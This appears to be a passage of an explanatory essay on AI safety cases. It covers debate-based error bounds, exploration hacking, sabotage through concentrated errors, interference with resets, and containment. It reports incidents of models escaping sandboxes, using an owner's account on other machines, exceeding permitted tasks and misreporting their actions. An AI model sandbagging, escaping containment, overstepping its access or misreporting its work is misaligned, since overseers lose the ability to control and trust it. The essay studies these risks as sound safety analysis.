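The standard result covers only convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor solution when a better one exists. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano expects a similar limit to hold in practice if a well-behaved model isn't much harder for training to find than a badly behaved one, but he hasn't proved it.

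A debate judge is also not a perfect objective. Buhl and colleagues therefore add a second term for the mistakes that debate doesn't catch:

limit on total harm ≈ ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

Suppose the worst decision does 1 unit of harm, the delay is 10 decisions and ε′ is 1%. Leaving out the unknown constants, the limit works out as follows:

| Decisions | Harm while adapting | Harm from uncaught mistakes | Total per decision |
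|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

Early on, most of the possible harm comes from slow adaptation, which faster retraining would reduce. Later, nearly all of it comes from mistakes that retraining can't correct because the judge approves them. The average possible harm approaches 0.01 units per decision, which is ε′ times the worst harm a mistake can do. The total possible harm keeps growing, so the company still has to decide how much harm it can tolerate over the whole period of use.

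For sabotage, Buhl and colleagues propose a simpler calculation. They assume every remaining error does as much damage as possible, then estimate how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose it needs 30 bad actions and takes 1,000 actions per session with a 1% error rate. It makes 10 errors per session on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million.

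A model that can choose where it fails might not make independent errors. If the 1% is an average over 100 sessions, the model could behave perfectly in 99 of them and take only bad actions in the last. The limit therefore has to hold within each session. The effects of bad actions must also not carry over between sessions, or three sessions with 10 bad actions each would add up to 30. The company resets the datacentre to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because they reason in the same way.

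### When one mistake can't be undone

Christiano defines ρ by imagining that the system behaves well after the decision, so a mistake adds to ρ only the harm that a well-behaved system couldn't later repair. If a single decision could destroy everything the company wants to protect, the limit on total harm is at least as large as everything the company could lose. The formula still holds, but it rules out no amount of loss. Retraining doesn't help, because the system can learn from the mistake only after making it.

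Even when mistakes are reversible, a long enough delay in responding to them can turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. In that time, an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions, about nine of them bad at an error rate of 1%. A hundred copies would take 90,000 actions, about 900 of them bad.

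Stopping a model, like retraining it, limits how many decisions it makes before someone intervenes. OpenAI said staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company later built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). This shortens the last step, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the command.

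Christiano warns that small decisions can add up to great harm. If people can't understand what an AI is doing, he writes, things can get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces". Retraining prevents this only if the training objective counts each small loss.

### Is research inside an AI company low-stakes?

Buhl and colleagues think a model that still makes errors can plausibly be accepted under the restrictions they describe. The oracle can influence the world only by persuading people, and the agent only through what leaves the datacentre. Resets limit how many coordinated actions the agent can take. The questions exclude value judgements, where people are more likely to be biased, and they assume the system is not extremely superhuman.

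The agent's paper also has to pass the same debate several times before anyone uses it. This helps much less if the judges share a blind spot that lets a false paper through. Repeating the debate also rejects some sound papers. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass five in a row only 77% of the time.

One objection is that resetting the datacentre doesn't undo what the company does with a false paper. If the company relies on the paper to train its next model, the harm could be large and hard to reverse. Buhl and colleagues hope that early systems will do alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended) that helps prevent later ones from causing a catastrophe, so some of these papers would be very important. They also admit that a paper could mislead using only technically true statements, and debates about whether it contains false claims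 might miss this.

Containment can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) alone to contain highly capable models. Buhl and colleagues assume that the datacentre is secure enough and leave the detailed argument that a model won't escape for later work.

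Companies also give their own models much more freedom than the sketch allows. IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees can let models use the wider internet, the company's chat system, its code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI relies on monitoring and other safeguards there, rather than keeping the models in an offline datacentre.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such deployment, in which a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards, and replayed a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The company reports that the new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. In one of those, the model logged into other running machines under its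 owner's account and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach colleagues' machines.

OpenAI was able to stop, add safeguards and try again, which is some evidence that internal errors can be low-stakes. But it tested the monitoring on failures it already knew about, and its own staff judged how severe the missed ones were. The stakes of internal research seem to depend much more on what the model can access than on whether the work is internal.

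### What nobody has proved yet

The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids certain strategies during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might be able to make a counterargument that exposes a whole class of false claims but never make it, so training never reinforces it. Performance would then level off just as it would if the model had learned to play well. Buhl and colleagues want a guarantee that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but don't know how to get one.

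They suggest freezing the prover and training its opponent further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, they would take that as evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking. However, an opponent that was also holding back could produce the same result. They also suggest training another model to predict how much reward unexplored strategies would bring, or looking inside the prover for signs of why it stopped improving. They think these methods are more likely to work here than in a general search for scheming, because whether a model is passing up reward is a fairly precise question.

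Arguments that are too complex to judge weaken the second claim. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could find with any realistic amount of computation. In older forms of debate, an opponent who couldn't point to the flaw lost, so such an argument could force at least a draw. Prover-estimator debate is designed to make this a losing strategy, but it works only on questions where small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the answer.

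That condition may often fail. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims, it is about 90% likely when each claim is 99.9% likely, but only 37% likely when each is 99% likely. A difference of less than one percentage point per claim changes the conclusion from likely to unlikely. The method gives no answer to such questions, which is safe but not useful, and nobody knows how many research questions are like this. Some knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project won't work, may not fit into step-by-step arguments.

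The third gap is human error. As with weak labels, systematic mistakes are the danger because the model can learn to exploit them. Developers could compare judges' rulings with known answers in mathematics, but judges who do well there might still be biased on open research questions. Buhl and colleagues don't know how much systematic error would be acceptable. The model that imitates the judges might also misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the model it is judging.

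Experiments on debate are of limited help. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when both had the same or nearly the same information. Most experiments have also used simple debates with few levels of argument. A system more capable than its judges might well have the same information as they do but understand it better, which is closer to the set-ups where debate hasn't helped.

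### Extending the argument to high stakes

In a low-stakes setting, a developer can correct a model's failure after it happens. Buhl and colleagues expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. A developer can't wait until such a system makes a serious mistake to retrain it, but tests may not reveal the problem beforehand. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, notes that some failures may be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use.

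One idea from Buhl and colleagues is to apply debate and retraining to possible actions before the model takes any of them. The model would propose many actions, and a mistaken proposal would do harm only if the model carried it out. As with best-of-N, though, always taking the highest-scoring proposal could favour those the judge overrates. Buhl and colleagues think this might keep the error rate stable but would only partly solve the problem that a single error can be too many.

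To detect exploration hacking, researchers may need a way to find situations in which a model behaves differently. They might also be able to use that method to produce tests that closely resemble real use.

Finally, Buhl and colleagues hope that people are less likely to misjudge severe errors than minor ones, so that the errors debate misses will be unimportant. This is plausible for obvious dangers, because a judge will probably notice a plan to delete every backup sooner than a misleading footnote. It is less plausible when the judge doesn't understand the subject, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, where some of the students' new errors were on cases that only the stronger model knew. Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident in any of these ideas.

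When Anthropic introduced its safety case sketches in 2024, it wrote that a high-stakes safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. An average error rate doesn't provide that bound unless the developer also knows how likely an error is to cause a catastrophe.

### Advice, rewards and actions

Burns and colleagues described two uses for a student, as an adviser and as a reward model. A developer could also let the student act on its own judgements. The debate sketch has a counterpart to each of these three uses: the oracle gives advice, the imitation judge provides rewards, and the agent acts.

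When a model is used as an adviser, its wrong answers do harm only if people act on them, so a safety case can accept a fairly high error rate if people can recognise the model's mistakes and keep checking for them. After months of good answers, they may check less. If they go from catching eight of every ten mistakes to catching two, they act on four times as many wrong answers, even though the model makes no more mistakes than before. Buhl and colleagues would require a separate argument for such a model that covers overreliance, misleading advice and attempts to manipulate or blackmail staff.

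For a reward model, the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Suppose a student model misjudges 16% of code, regardless of what the code contains. It approves 84% of safe code and 16% of unsafe code, so training still favours safe code. Another student is wrong only 1% of the time, but it approves all unsafe code that handles refunds. Training can push a system towards writing such code, so a developer would be better off with the first student. The developer therefore needs evidence that the reward model has no systematic errors for training to exploit, which a low error rate doesn't provide.

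Correcting a reward model also doesn't correct the systems it has already trained. If a developer finds the problem with refund code and fixes the student, the systems that the student trained still have what they learned from its mistaken rewards. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines recommend tracking where a misaligned model has supplied data or scores, so that developers can remove the effects later.

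An agent acting alone makes many decisions in a row, often without anyone checking them first. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one. To reduce that to 1%, the developer would need an error rate of about 0.02% per step. A higher rate could be acceptable if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes, but the rate would need to be even lower if one of the steps could do irreversible damage. OpenAI found that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so an error rate measured on short tasks may understate the risk of longer ones.

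### Decisions at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI made several relevant decisions in 2026, though none was a test of the debate sketch. At the start of the year, the company's general rule was qualitative. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. By August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

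That month, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security reports that the company requires "more evidence of alignment", along with checks on the model's behaviour and safeguards, before it proceeds. The report does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

A clearer case of rejection came on 28 September, when OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the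 report didn't name.

Mint reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or slackening when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. With a single average score, this improvement could have offset the failures, but OpenAI seems to have required the model to meet its standard on particular kinds of behaviour.

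None of these reports gives the bar as a number, and none mentions PGR. OpenAI may have used numbers internally, since evaluations usually produce scores. But it doesn't appear to have published a maximum error rate for the decision, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the bar before seeing the results.

On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

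The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* cover reinforcement learning, not deployment. They recommend penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests, keeping records that an agent can't alter, and monitoring for misaligned actions as they happen. They also call for "blocking thresholds" on how far a model recognises that it is being tested. The article gives no values for these thresholds, which would limit test awareness rather than wrong answers. They could still make a measured error rate more reliable, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in use.

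IT之家 reports that under the guidelines, senior leaders would make the final decision. Several would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Those responsible for the run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The leaders could veto a run over problems that no score measures, but without a published limit, outsiders would have little basis for judging whether they had been strict enough.

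In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage, it considers whether the combined safeguards are enough for the model's capabilities and access. During training, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet fully trust the model's alignment. This resembles the fourth claim in the debate sketch, that the setting makes the remaining errors tolerable, but the sketch also requires a limit on how often those errors occur.

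OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December. They would base the limits partly on a different numerical measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity could help decide when a developer needs a safety case, but two models that predict text equally well could still make very different numbers of harmful mistakes.
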